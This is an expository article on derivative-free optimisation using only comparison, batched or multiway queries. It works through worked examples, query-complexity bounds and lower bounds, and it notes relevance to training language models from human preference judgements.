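# Optimising a function from choices among several options, and what the query bounds mean for preference-based training

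## What does it mean to optimise something you can only compare?

Comparison-based optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation in which a learner (the person or program running the search) looks for the lowest point of a function without seeing the function's values. The learner can only pick two or more points and ask which is best. Researchers study how many such questions the learner needs to get close to the lowest point, and whether including more points in each question helps.

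An eye test is an example of optimising by comparison, which *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) uses alongside the fitting of hearing aids. A lens correction for one eye consists of three numbers: the power of the lens, the extra power that corrects astigmatism (the "cylinder"), and the angle of the cylinder. *Evaluation of a New Algorithm‐Based Approach in Subjective Refraction* (Salah-Mabed, Péan and Gatinel, 2026) describes how the practitioner starts from a machine's measurement of the eye, then adjusts the numbers separately according to what the patient reports, using test lenses in steps of 0.25 dioptres. To set the cylinder, the practitioner flips a special lens in front of the eye and the patient picks the better of two blurred images. *Retinal Image Simulation of Subjective Refraction Techniques* covers this test in detail. The amount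 of blur is a function f of the three numbers. The practitioner wants to minimise f, but neither the practitioner nor the patient can read off its value.

### Comparing and scoring

The practitioner could instead ask the patient to score every lens from 0 to 100. In principle, a score holds far more information, since a comparison has only two possible answers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with people in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 participants. Some participants gave numbers, and the others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger one. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so they could compare the two groups directly.

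Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than comparisons derived from numerical answers in all seven tasks. Participants got 17% of direct comparisons wrong for distances between cities, against 46% of derived ones. The error rates were 6% and 18% for the areas of circles. The gap was small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), which have no true answer, so the figures measure disagreement among participants. Comparing was also faster in every task, partly because one answer covers two items.

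Scoring also has advantages. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can take less effort to give than a comparison, and that a few of them show roughly how good an item is. Comparisons separate items of similar quality better, and they avoid the problem that a thumbs-up may mean different things to different judges. An optimiser spends much of its time on points that lie close together, so the case for comparisons is stronger here than in, say, a first sift of job applicants.

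The question arises for AI because developers train language models on people's judgements of the models' outputs, and people can more easily say which of two things is better than score each one (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026, *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*). According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the largest decision in collecting such data is whether to use rankings or ratings.

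### Gradients, values, comparisons

Optimisation theorists sort problems by what the learner can observe about the function f. The learner can get information about f only by querying a source called an oracle. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) defines the two standard kinds. A first-order oracle returns the value of f at a point and the gradient, ∇f, a vector that points in the direction of steepest increase and whose length is the slope in that direction. A zeroth-order oracle returns only the value.

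A comparison oracle gives less information than a zeroth-order oracle, so *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles* (2021) calls it "sub-zeroth-order". In the eye test, a first-order answer would tell the practitioner which way to turn all three dials and how quickly the blur would clear. A zeroth-order answer would be a blur reading, such as 6.2. The patient gives only a comparison, such as "the second one".

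A learner with exact values can compare any two points, and can get a good estimate of the slope between two nearby points by measuring f at both. A learner with only comparisons can never recover the values, as the last part of this section explains. Chewi remarks that it is difficult to find a function that one needs to optimise but cannot even evaluate. Such functions come mainly from human judgement.

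### Convex, smooth and strongly convex functions

Some assumption about the shape of f is necessary even when the learner sees exact values. Chewi gives a result for functions on a d-dimensional cube of side 1 whose values at any two points differ by at most the largest gap between the points in any single coordinate. To guarantee getting within 0.05 of the minimum, a deterministic method may need 10 queries in one dimension, 100 in two, and ten billion in ten. The usual assumption is that f is convex, so that what the learner finds near one point gives it information about f everywhere else.

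In the formulas below, ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ is how much f would change from x to y if its slope stayed the same as at x, and ‖y − x‖ is the distance from x to y. Each formula holds for every pair of points x and y.

A differentiable function f is **convex** if f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y. This means its graph never falls below any of its tangent lines, so f takes its lowest value at any point where the graph is level.

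A function f is **L-smooth** if f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y. At every point, a parabola of the same fixed width touches the graph and never goes below it. The constant L caps how sharply the graph can bend upwards, which rules out kinks such as the tip of a V.

A function f is **strongly convex** if, for some μ > 0, f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y. The right-hand side is a parabola that touches the graph at x and otherwise fits underneath it, so the graph is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere and has exactly one lowest point. A trough with a flat floor is convex but not strongly convex.

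The function x² on a line is convex, L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, with L = μ = 2. Most of the results below are for convex, L-smooth functions. Strong convexity is an extra assumption that makes the search easier.

### Counting queries

A point is ε-optimal if the value of f there is within ε of the minimum. The query complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number of queries with which some method can reach an ε-optimal point on every function in the class. Chewi explains that the definition needs a class because a method for a single function could output the right answer without making any queries. Query complexity doesn't count computing time, which suits problems where a person has to answer each query.

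On its own, ε says little about difficulty. An error of 0.1 is excellent if the search began a million units above the minimum and useless if it began 0.1 above. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, therefore measure accuracy by

A = LR²/ε,

where R is a bound on the distance from the starting point to a minimiser. (In the eye test, R would bound how far off the machine's first measurement can be.) The smoothness formula implies that the starting point is at most LR²/2 above the minimum, so A compares the size of the problem at the outset with the error that the learner will accept at the end. With L = 2 and R = 3, the search starts at most 9 above the minimum. An ε of 9 gives A = 2, and the starting point already qualifies. An ε of 0.09 gives A = 200.

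A has no units. Multiplying f by 5 raises L from 2 to 10 and the matching tolerance from 0.09 to 0.45, so A is still 200. Halving the unit of length doubles R to 6 and reduces L to 0.5, so LR² is still 18.

Theorists state query complexity up to constant factors. O(d) queries means at most some fixed multiple of d, and Ω(d) means at least some fixed multiple of d. A tilde, as in Õ(d), means the formula also omits factors that grow like a logarithm of d or A, or like a power of such a logarithm. Logarithms grow slowly (the base-2 logarithm of a thousand is about 10, and of a million about 20), but a hidden factor of 20 would still matter to someone paying for the answers.

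### Four kinds of question

Suppose four points have the values f(x₁) = 7, f(x₂) = 2, f(x₃) = 5 and f(x₄) = 3. The learner cannot see these values, so before it asks any questions, the points could be in any of 24 orders.

A comparison query takes two points, x and y, and shows which has the smaller value of f. This one-bit answer, the sign of f(x) − f(y), is called sign feedback. In *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues specify that the oracle may return either answer if the two values are equal.

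*Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) extends this in two ways. In a batched query, the learner chooses m pairs before seeing any answers and gets one bit back for each pair. In a multiway query, or argmin query, the learner submits m points and finds out only which one is best.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) defines the ranking query, which returns the best k of m points in order. Comparisons (m = 2, k = 1) and multiway queries (k = 1, any m) are special cases, and setting k = m gives a full ranking.

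| Query | Answer | Pairs settled (of 6) | Orders left (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: x₁ or x₂? | x₂ | 1 | 12 |
| Batched: x₁ or x₂? x₃ or x₄? | x₂; x₄ | 2 | 6 |
| Multiway: which of the four is best? | x₂ | 3 | 6 |
| Ranking, k = 2: which two are best, in order? | x₂, x₄ | 5 | 2 |
| Full ranking | x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁ | 6 | 1 |

In the second and third rows, the multiway answer settles three pairs and the batch only two, yet both leave six possible orders. All three of the multiway pairs involve x₂, and the answer does not rank the other three options against each other. A choice among four options has four possible answers, the same number as two yes-or-no questions have together.

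The letter m counts pairs in a batched query but points in a multiway query. A batch with m = 4 therefore returns four bits, while a multiway query with m = 4 returns the equivalent of two. Each counts as one query, regardless of how much work the judge has to do.

### What no comparison can reveal

Even from the full ranking, the learner cannot work out the values of f. Multiplying f by 5 changes the values at the four points to 35, 10, 25 and 15, but their order stays the same, and so does the answer to every question in the table. This holds for any points, because 5f(x) − 5f(y) has the same sign as f(x) − f(y).

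The gradient of 5f points the same way as the gradient of f and is five times as long. Comparisons give identical answers for f and 5f, so a learner cannot tell which length is correct, however many queries it makes. Chen and colleagues give a short proof using the functions z and 2z on a line, whose slopes are 1 and 2. Any method must produce the same estimate g for both, apart from its own random choices. The two squared errors, (g − 1)² and (g − 2)², add up to at least 1/2 whatever g is, so for one of the functions the average squared error is at least 1/4. The argument depends on exact answers, since a judge who errs more often on close calls reveals something about the size of the gap between the options' values.

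This argument does not apply to the direction of the gradient, which is the same for f and 5f. The normalised gradient, ∇f/‖∇f‖, gives this direction as a vector of length 1 and is defined wherever the gradient is not zero. Exact comparisons are enough to approximate it.

Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, show that any strictly increasing rescaling of f, not just multiplication by a positive constant, leaves every comparison unchanged. They illustrate this with three functions on the plane that give the same answer to every comparison. The first is the distance from the origin, which is convex. The second is the logarithm of one plus that distance, which is not convex. The third equals this logarithm up to distance 1 and then jumps up to the distance itself, so it is not continuous.

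Whether f is convex and smooth thus depends partly on its scale, and no scale has been chosen in the eye test. The assumptions are therefore weaker than they look, because it is enough for some increasing rescaling of the patient's blur to be convex and smooth. A method that uses only comparisons will run exactly as it would on that rescaled function, so a guarantee for convex smooth functions applies. However, ε then measures the error on the rescaled function, in units that may mean nothing to the patient.

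## How can a one-bit answer show which way to move?

Exact comparisons never reveal how long the gradient is, but they do carry information about where it points. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Dueling Convex Optimization*, built a descent method in which a single comparison decides each step. From the current point w, the learner

1. draws a random direction u, a vector of length 1 with every direction equally likely;
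2. compares w + γu with w − γu, two points at a short distance γ on either side of w;
3. moves a distance η from w towards the better of the two.

In symbols, if s is the sign of f(w + γu) − f(w − γu), the new point is w − ηsu.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂², whose minimum is at (0, 0), and suppose the learner is at w = (2.5, −3), where f is 24.25. The gradient there is (5, −12), though the learner doesn't know this. If the draw gives u = (0.8, 0.6), the slope along u is 5 × 0.8 − 12 × 0.6 = −3.2, so w + γu wins. With η = 0.1 the learner moves to (2.58, −2.94), where f is lower, at about 23.94. But the learner is now slightly further from the minimum, with the squared distance up from 15.25 to 15.30. The method relies on the average over all possible draws of u, and on average the squared distance falls by about 0.47.

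Duels along a random direction first appeared in work on search engines. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, compared a ranking formula with a randomly altered version of it, using clicks on a mixture of the two result lists to decide the winner. If the altered formula wins, their method moves the current formula in that direction; otherwise it leaves the formula unchanged. They bounded the total regret, which is the share of users who would have preferred the best formula to the ones shown, summed over all rounds. Over T rounds it grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Their proof assumes that a user's chance of picking the better list varies smoothly with the gap in quality. Exact comparisons jump from one answer to the other, so Saha, Koren and Mansour needed a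 different argument.

### The average step

When γ is small, s is the sign of ⟨n, u⟩, where n is the normalised gradient at w. This sign is positive if u points uphill and negative if u points downhill.

Each u has a mirror image with the same part along n and the opposite part perpendicular to n. The two are equally likely and lead to the same answer, so their perpendicular parts cancel in the average of su. Multiplying by s makes every part along n point uphill, so these parts add up. The average of su is therefore n times the average size of ⟨n, u⟩.

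To find that size, turn the axes so that n lies along the first one. Then ⟨n, u⟩ is just the first coordinate of u. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical coordinate has a size of around 1/√d. In high dimensions the average size is √(2/π) times this, which gives

average of su ≈ (0.8/√d) n.

For d = 100 the factor is 0.08. A step of length 1 therefore moves the learner 0.08 downhill on average, and almost all of its length goes sideways. The downhill movements add up, while the sideways ones point in random directions and mostly cancel. If the gradient kept the same direction for 100 steps of length 1, the learner would end up about 8 units downhill and 10 units to the side. After 10,000 steps, it would be about 800 units downhill and 100 to the side.

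The learner also has to choose γ. By smoothness, f(w + γu) − f(w − γu) is within Lγ² of 2γ⟨∇f(w), u⟩, so the answer can be misleading only when u is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A smaller γ makes such draws rarer. Convexity guarantees that the gradient is not tiny while f(w) is more than ε above its minimum, so the learner can fix one sufficiently small γ in advance, which has no drawback when the answers are exact.

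### Why about dA comparisons are enough

The proof has to show that the squared distance from w to a minimiser x* shrinks on average by a definite amount per step, as long as f(w) is more than ε above the minimum.

First, the direction n must have a definite component pointing away from x*. Consider the point y = x* + √(2ε/L) n, a short way uphill from the minimiser. The gradient at x* is zero, so smoothness gives f(y) ≤ f(x*) + (L/2)(2ε/L) = f(x*) + ε, which is less than f(w). Convexity puts the graph of f above its tangent at w, so y can be lower than w only if ⟨n, y − w⟩ is negative. Substituting the definition of y gives

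⟨n, w − x*⟩ > √(2ε/L).

Next, expand the squared distance after one step:

‖w − ηsu − x*‖² = ‖w − x*‖² − 2η⟨su, w − x*⟩ + η².

On average, su is (0.8/√d) n, so the middle term lowers the squared distance by at least 2η(0.8/√d)√(2ε/L). The last term raises it by η², which can exceed this reduction if the step is too long, while a very short step makes little progress. The best choice is η = 0.8√(2ε/(Ld)), which lowers the squared distance by an average of at least η², or about 1.3ε/(Ld), per step.

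The squared distance starts at R² or less and cannot go below zero. The average number of steps before the learner first reaches an ε-optimal point is therefore at most R² divided by 1.3ε/(Ld), or about 0.8dA.

Section 1 used L = 2, R = 3 and ε = 0.09, which gave A = 200. In 100 dimensions, the step length is then 0.024 and the squared distance falls by about 0.00057 per step. The bound is about 15,700 steps.

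Saha, Koren and Mansour prove the same O(dA) rate with a much larger constant. They use 1/20 where the calculation above has 0.8, and they set aside half of the progress to cover misleading answers. This gives about 966dA steps, or 19 million in the example. That is more than a thousand times the count above, and the difference comes from the proof, not the method.

They also point out that standard non-accelerated methods have the same rate when the learner sees exact function values. For methods of this type, then, seeing only comparisons does not worsen the dependence on d or A, though faster methods exist for both kinds of learner.

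### Keeping the best point

Ordinary gradient descent takes steps proportional to the length of the gradient, so its steps shrink as the slope flattens near the minimum. A learner with only comparisons cannot measure how steep the slope is, so it keeps taking steps of length η and may reach an ε-optimal point and then leave it without detecting it.

Saha, Koren and Mansour deal with this by storing the best point so far. After each step, the learner compares the new point with the stored one and stores the better one. The walk continues from the new point even if it is worse. At the end, the learner returns the stored point, which is at least as good as every point on the walk. The second comparison per step brings the example to about 31,400 comparisons.

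The learner still cannot tell when the stored point is good enough, so it has to choose the number of steps in advance, which requires knowing L, R and ε. In some problems it must also stay within limits, such as the range of lens powers in an eye test. Saha, Feldman and colleagues move any point that lands outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside. If the set is convex and contains x*, this never takes the learner further from x*.

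All of this assumes that f is the same function in every comparison. Saha, Koren and Mansour use an example with two options to show what goes wrong otherwise. In 99% of comparisons, the first option has a loss of 0.01 and the second has a loss of 0. In the other 1%, the first has a loss of 0 and the second has a loss of 1. The second option wins 99% of the time, but its average loss is 0.01, slightly above the first option's 0.0099. If the loss of 1 were 0.1 instead, the second option's average would fall to 0.001 and it would be the better choice. The answers are the same in both cases, so no number of comparisons can show which option has the lower average loss.

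### Restarting when the function is strongly convex

If f is μ-strongly convex, a point with a nearly minimal value is also close to the minimiser x*, because f(x) is at least (μ/2)‖x − x*‖² above the minimum. Saha, Koren and Mansour use this to run the method in phases.

Suppose a phase starts at a distance of at most r from x*, and the learner aims for a gap of μr²/4. When it reaches that gap, the squared distance to x* is at most r²/2, half the original bound. The number of comparisons a phase needs depends on its relative accuracy, which is Lr² divided by μr²/4, or 4L/μ. This ratio doesn't depend on r, so every phase needs O(dL/μ) comparisons to halve the bound on the squared distance. The next phase starts from the best point of the last one and uses steps shorter by a factor of √2.

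About log₂(A/2) phases are enough, so the total number of comparisons is O(d(L/μ) log A). For a fixed function and starting point, this total grows like log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, whereas without restarts it is proportional to 1/ε.

Restarts save steps when the target accuracy is high. Take d = 100 and L/μ = 10. By the same rough count as before, each phase takes about 3,100 steps. For A = 200, the learner needs seven phases, or 22,000 steps, which is more than the 15,700 it needs without restarts. For A = 2,000,000, it needs 20 phases and about 63,000 steps, compared with 157 million without restarts.

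Saha, Koren and Mansour note that Jamieson, Nowak and Recht had already reached this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, by searching along one coordinate at a time. That approach can fail without strong convexity.

### Estimating the whole direction

The learner can also stay at w and ask enough questions to determine n closely before moving. Zhang and Li described a way to do this in 2024, and Richtárik and Mahran use a version of it with an exact count of comparisons.

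The basic test compares f(w + hv) with f(w) for a small h. The result shows whether f rises or falls along v, unless the slope along v is very close to zero. The routine has three stages.

**Signs.** The learner tests each of the d coordinate axes to find out whether the gradient's coordinate there is positive or negative.

The learner then runs a **tournament** to look for the coordinate with the largest size. To compare coordinates i and j, it tests the direction that goes uphill along axis i and equally far downhill along axis j. The slope in that direction is the size of coordinate i minus the size of coordinate j, so its sign shows which is larger. The learner compares the larger one with the next coordinate, and after d − 1 tests it is left with the largest coordinate or one very close to it in size.

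For each other coordinate, the learner uses bisection to find its ratio to the size of the winner. It repeatedly tests the middle of the interval where the ratio can lie and discards half.

In the earlier example, w = (2.5, −3) and the gradient is (5, −12). Two sign tests show that the gradient's first coordinate is positive and its second is negative. To compare their sizes in the tournament, the learner tests the direction (−1, −1), which is downhill along the first axis and uphill along the second. The slope in that direction is −5 + 12 = 7, so f rises, which shows that the second coordinate is larger in absolute value.

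The learner still has to find the ratio, which is 5/12, or about 0.417. To check whether it is above or below a number b, the learner tests the direction (1, b), along which the slope is 5 − 12b. The routine starts with the interval from −2 to 2, which leaves some room for error.

| b | Slope (the learner sees only the sign) | Where the ratio can be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | −7 | 0 to 1 |
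| 0.5 | −1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 |

The midpoint of the last interval is 0.4375, so the estimated direction is (0.4375, −1). After eight comparisons in total, this estimate is one degree from the true direction.

In d dimensions, Richtárik and Mahran need 2d − 1 comparisons for the first two stages and ⌈log₂(16√d/ξ)⌉ for each of the d − 1 ratios, where the brackets mean rounding up. The total is O(d log(d/ξ)) comparisons, which give a vector of length 1 within ξ/2 of n. Getting within 0.01 of n in 100 dimensions takes 1,486 comparisons.

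The logarithm contains d because small errors in many ratios add up, so each ratio has to be accurate to about ξ/√d. Tao and colleagues remove this d by choosing better axes. They start with d perpendicular axes in a random orientation, test the sign of the slope along each one, flip any that point downhill, and add them up. In high dimensions this sum is typically about 37 degrees from the gradient. They then turn the axes so that the first lies along the sum. A fixed share of the gradient now lies along that axis, so most of the other ratios must be small, and the learner can begin each bisection from a short interval.

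This brings the total down to O(d log(1/ξ)). The method succeeds with probability at least 2/3, and repetition can raise that probability. Tao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this total by more than a constant factor, because the number of directions that differ from each other by at least ξ grows roughly like (1/ξ)^d, and a two-valued answer can at best halve the number of candidates. In their tests in 100 dimensions, reaching a target error of 0.01 took 1,321 comparisons on average.

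For plain descent, the extra accuracy takes more comparisons than it saves. Even with perfect directions, the calculation behind the dA bound requires about A/2 steps. In the running example, that means 100 steps of 1,486 comparisons each, or almost 150,000 comparisons, against 31,400 for the random steps. The errors in the estimates also have to stay well below √(2/A), which is 0.1 here, because the errors of a fixed routine may all point the same way, whereas random sideways movements cancel over many steps. Full direction estimates are more useful in the faster methods, which gain more from each direction than one short step.

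### When only a few coordinates matter

All the query bounds so far are at least proportional to d. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) avoids this for functions whose gradient lies mostly along a few axes. The method requires the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates to add up to at most √s times the gradient's length, for some s much smaller than d. Any gradient with at most s non-zero coordinates satisfies this condition.

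The method uses one-bit compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that recovers a sparse signal from the signs of random measurements. The learner compares w with nearby points in many random directions. It then searches the vectors that meet the sparsity condition for the one that agrees best with all the answers. For a fixed accuracy, the number of comparisons is proportional to s log(2d/s). With s = 10 and d = 10,000, this expression is about 76.

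In the bound that Cai and colleagues use, halving the estimator's error takes 16 times as many comparisons, while bisection needs only one more per ratio. The learner also has to know a suitable s. The full method, SCOBO, combines the estimator with normalised gradient descent. It needs Õ(s/ε^(3/2)) comparisons if the function satisfies a weaker form of strong convexity and the chance of a wrong answer is fixed.

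Tao and colleagues tested SCOBO against their own estimator on the 100-dimensional extended Rosenbrock function, which is not convex. After 200 steps of normalised descent, their estimator had reduced the function's value to 2.6, about as low as with exact directions (3.1), while SCOBO was still above 10. The test favours their estimator because it used about 926 comparisons per step where SCOBO used 100, and because every coordinate of the Rosenbrock function matters, so SCOBO had no sparsity to exploit.

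## What is gained by asking for the best of several points?

The random-direction method of section 2 learns one sign per step, so most of each step is perpendicular to the gradient. A learner that collects several signs before moving can pick a better direction. In *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences*, Saha and colleagues analyse two ways to collect them, the batched and multiway queries of section 1. Batches suit cases where answers come back too slowly for the learner to adjust after each one. People answer multiway queries whenever they choose a restaurant from a map or a video from a page of suggestions.

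### Averaging a batch of signs

For a batched query, the learner draws m random directions u₁, …, u_m, each of length 1 and independent of the others. It compares w + γuᵢ with w − γuᵢ for each i and gets back the signs s₁, …, s_m. It then averages the results,

g = (s₁u₁ + … + s_m u_m)/m,

and moves to w − ηg. With m = 1 this is the method of section 2.

Each sᵢuᵢ is (0.8/√d)n on average, where n is the normalised gradient, so the average of g is also (0.8/√d)n, whatever m is. A larger batch helps by shrinking the part of g perpendicular to the gradient, because the perpendicular parts of the different sᵢuᵢ point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. In 100 dimensions, the perpendicular part of a single sᵢuᵢ has a length of nearly 1. The perpendicular part of g has a length of about 0.2 with a batch of 25 and about 0.1 with a batch of 100, while the part along the gradient stays at 0.08.

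To see what this does to the number of rounds, the learner's progress calculation from section 2 needs the squared length of g. Multiplying out gives m terms ‖sᵢuᵢ‖², each equal to 1, and m(m − 1) cross terms ⟨sᵢuᵢ, sⱼuⱼ⟩, each equal to 0.64/d on average. Dividing by m² gives

average of ‖g‖² ≈ (1/m)(1 + 0.64(m − 1)/d).

In section 2, a step raised the squared distance to the minimiser by η² and lowered it by an amount proportional to η. Now the increase is only η²‖g‖², which is about m times smaller, and the reduction is the same as before. The learner can therefore take η about m times as large, and each round brings about m times as much progress. The number of rounds comes to about

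0.8(dA/m)(1 + 0.64(m − 1)/d).

When m is much smaller than d, the last bracket is close to 1, and at m = d it is only about 1.64. The number of rounds therefore follows the O(dA/m) rate that Saha and colleagues prove for m ≤ d. For larger batches, the bracket grows almost in proportion to m, which cancels the gain from increasing m. The number of rounds levels off at A/2, which is what a learner who knows the gradient's direction perfectly would need.

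In the running example (d = 100, A = 200), the number of rounds falls from 15,700 to 1,660 with m = 10, to 256 with m = 100, and to 116 with m = 1,000. It never goes below 100, however large m is.

Batching reduces the number of rounds but not the number of comparisons. With m = 10, the 1,660 rounds contain 16,600 comparisons, slightly more than the original 15,700. With m = 100, the 256 rounds contain 25,600. The extra comparisons are needed because the random directions overlap. If the learner made the directions in each batch perpendicular to each other, as Tao and colleagues do in their estimator, the cross terms would vanish and 157 rounds would be enough with m = 100.

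For every class of functions, a batched method can cut the number of rounds by at most a factor of m compared with the best one-at-a-time method, because a learner restricted to single comparisons can ask the m questions of a batch one after another and wait until the end of the batch to use the answers.

The published proof has an error in its constants. It uses the conservative value 1/20 where the calculation above has 0.8, and with 1/20 the stated step length is too long because the increase in squared distance outweighs the reduction. Halving the step fixes the proof without changing the rate.

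### Reading several signs off one winner

A multiway query returns only the name of the winner, yet with a suitable choice of points the learner can read off log₂ m signs from it. Let ℓ be log₂ m, rounded down to a whole number. From the current point w, the learner

1. draws ℓ random directions u₁, …, u_ℓ;
2. forms all the points w + γ(±u₁ ± u₂ … ± u_ℓ), one for each of the 2^ℓ combinations of signs;
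3. asks which of these points is best;
4. moves from w towards the winner.

The points are the corners of a small, usually skewed box centred on w. With ℓ = 2 the box is a parallelogram with four corners, and with ℓ = 3 it has eight.

Suppose the gradient at w is (3, −4). The learner doesn't know this and has drawn u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The slope is 3 along u₁ and 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.4 along u₂. With γ = 0.01, the four corners are as follows.

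| Signs of u₁ and u₂ | Position relative to w | Approximate change in f |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | (0.016, 0.008) | +0.016 |
| (+, −) | (0.004, −0.008) | +0.044 |
| (−, +) | (−0.004, 0.008) | −0.044 |
| (−, −) | (−0.016, −0.008) | −0.016 |

The judge picks (−, +). The learner compares this winner with the corners that differ from it in one sign. The corner (+, +) differs only in the sign of u₁, and it lost, so f falls in the direction −u₁. The corner (−, −) differs only in the sign of u₂, and it also lost, so f falls in the direction +u₂. Two comparisons, one along u₁ and one along u₂, would have given the same two signs.

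Averaging the two downhill directions gives (−u₁ + u₂)/2 = (−0.2, 0.4). This vector points from w to the winning corner, which is why step 4 can be simple. It is about 10 degrees from the direction of steepest descent, (−0.6, 0.8). In high dimensions the angle would be far larger, as it is for a batch of two.

The method works because f is almost a straight slope at such a small scale. Write v₁, …, v_ℓ for the signs at a corner. The change in f from w to that corner is then approximately

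γ(v₁⟨∇f(w), u₁⟩ + … + v_ℓ⟨∇f(w), u_ℓ⟩).

Each sign affects only its own term, so the lowest corner is the one where every term is negative. The winning corner therefore has all ℓ signs right at once. As in section 2, curvature rarely causes errors if γ is small enough.

Since each sign depends only on its own random direction, the ℓ results are as independent as those from a batch of ℓ comparisons. The rest of the analysis is the same with ℓ in place of m, and Saha and colleagues obtain a rate of O(dA/log m) multiway queries when log₂ m is at most d.

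The published version of the method shortens the random directions to length 1/√ℓ, which keeps the corners about γ away from w however many directions there are. It also uses the shortened directions in the step, which makes the step √ℓ times too short for the stated rate. An implementation can correct this by using directions of length 1 for the step.

### Why the other comparisons add nothing

The method uses only log₂ m of the m − 1 pairwise comparisons that a multiway answer implies. With 1,024 points, it uses 10 of the 1,023 comparisons.

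In the example, the ignored comparison is between the winner (−, +) and the opposite corner (+, −). It shows that f falls in the direction −u₁ + u₂. The learner already knows that f falls along −u₁ and along u₂, so if f is linear, it must also fall along their sum.

The same holds for any number of directions. If a corner differs from the winner in several signs, the difference in f between the two is the sum of the differences from changing each sign separately. Each of these favours the winner, so the result of the comparison is already known.

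Saha and colleagues say further pairs are redundant because their gradient estimates would be linearly dependent, meaning combinations of those the learner already has. Linear dependence does not fully explain the redundancy. The tournament of section 2 also tests combinations of axes whose signs the learner knows, but the learner still gains information because the two slopes have opposing effects and it cannot predict the outcome. In the multiway query, the slopes all have effects in the same direction, so the learner can predict the outcome.

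Using the redundant comparisons would not change the direction of the step. Suppose the learner adds up the differences "winner minus loser" over all m − 1 losers. The corners are centred on w, so the sum is m times the difference "winner minus w", which points in the direction the learner was already going to take.

The learner still doesn't know which slope is steeper, and would need to ask another question to find out. In the example, (−, −) is better than (+, +) because the slope is steeper along u₁ than along u₂.

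### What a longer list costs

The table applies the rough count from above to the running example. It leaves out the extra comparison per round with which the learner keeps track of the best point so far. (With multiway queries that can be cheap: the learner can save up m − 1 new points and ask once whether any of them beats the stored one.)

| m | Batched queries | Points shown | Multiway queries | Points shown |
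|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,900 | 31,600 | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 | 31,600 |
| 16 | 1,080 | 34,400 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 64 | 344 | 44,000 | 2,700 | 173,000 |

Going from two points to four halves the number of multiway queries, and the judge looks at hardly any more points in total, because four points yield two signs, the same two points per sign as an ordinary comparison. Longer lists require more points per sign. Eight points yield three signs, 16 yield four and 1,024 yield ten, so with lists of 1,024 the method needs 1,660 queries and the judge looks at 1.7 million points. Lists of five, six or seven points are no better than lists of four, because the method rounds down to a power of two.

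Whether a long list is worthwhile therefore depends on how much work it adds for the judge. Lists longer than four waste effort if the judge has to study every point. But when the judge is a shopper who looks through a page of 16 products anyway, the learner gets four signs from a single query.

Instead of using the box of corners, the learner could draw m independent random directions, show the points w + γu₁, …, w + γu_m and move towards the winner. By the same kind of calculation, this takes about 9,400 queries with m = 4, compared with 7,900 for the box, and about 3,200 with m = 16, compared with 4,000 for the box. When m is large, the best of m random directions has a downhill part close to √(2 ln m/d), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the number of queries depends on the square of this. The gain is therefore again proportional to log m, with a somewhat better constant for long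 lists. The box makes the proof easy because it reduces a multiway query to a batch of comparisons.

### Why the gain stops at log m

Two different designs give the same logarithmic gain because a query with m possible answers gives at most log₂ m bits of information. Saha and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound by counting the minimiser's possible locations. The version below fills in some steps that their sketch treats loosely.

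The functions f(x) = ‖x − x*‖², one for each possible minimiser x* in the ball of radius 1 around the origin, are among the easiest convex functions to optimise. They curve equally in every direction, with L = μ = 2. Each has a minimum value of 0, so a point is ε-optimal exactly when it lies within √ε of x*.

We can place as many candidates for x* in the ball as possible, with any two more than 2√ε apart. No point then lies within √ε of two candidates, so a learner must narrow them down to one to guarantee an ε-optimal answer.

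If we fit as many candidates as possible into the unit ball, the balls of radius 2√ε around them must together cover it, since any uncovered point would have room for another candidate. Each of these balls has (2√ε)^d times the volume of the unit ball, so the number of candidates N is at least (1/(2√ε))^d.

Imagine an opponent who answers the queries and settles on x* only at the end. Each multiway query sorts the remaining candidates into m groups, according to which of the m points would win if that candidate were the minimiser. The opponent names the point with the largest group. That group holds at least 1/m of the remaining candidates, and all of them are consistent with every answer so far. After t queries at least N/mᵗ candidates remain. If there are two or more, the opponent can pick one for which the learner's final answer is wrong. The learner therefore needs mᵗ ≥ N, which means

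t ≥ log₂ N / log₂ m ≥ d log₂(1/(4ε)) / (2 log₂ m).

For small ε this is Ω(d log(1/ε)/log m).

With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, there are at least 5¹⁰⁰ candidates. A search that starts at the centre of the ball has R = 1, so A is 200, as in the running example. The learner needs at least 233 comparisons, 59 queries with m = 16, or 24 queries with m = 1,024.

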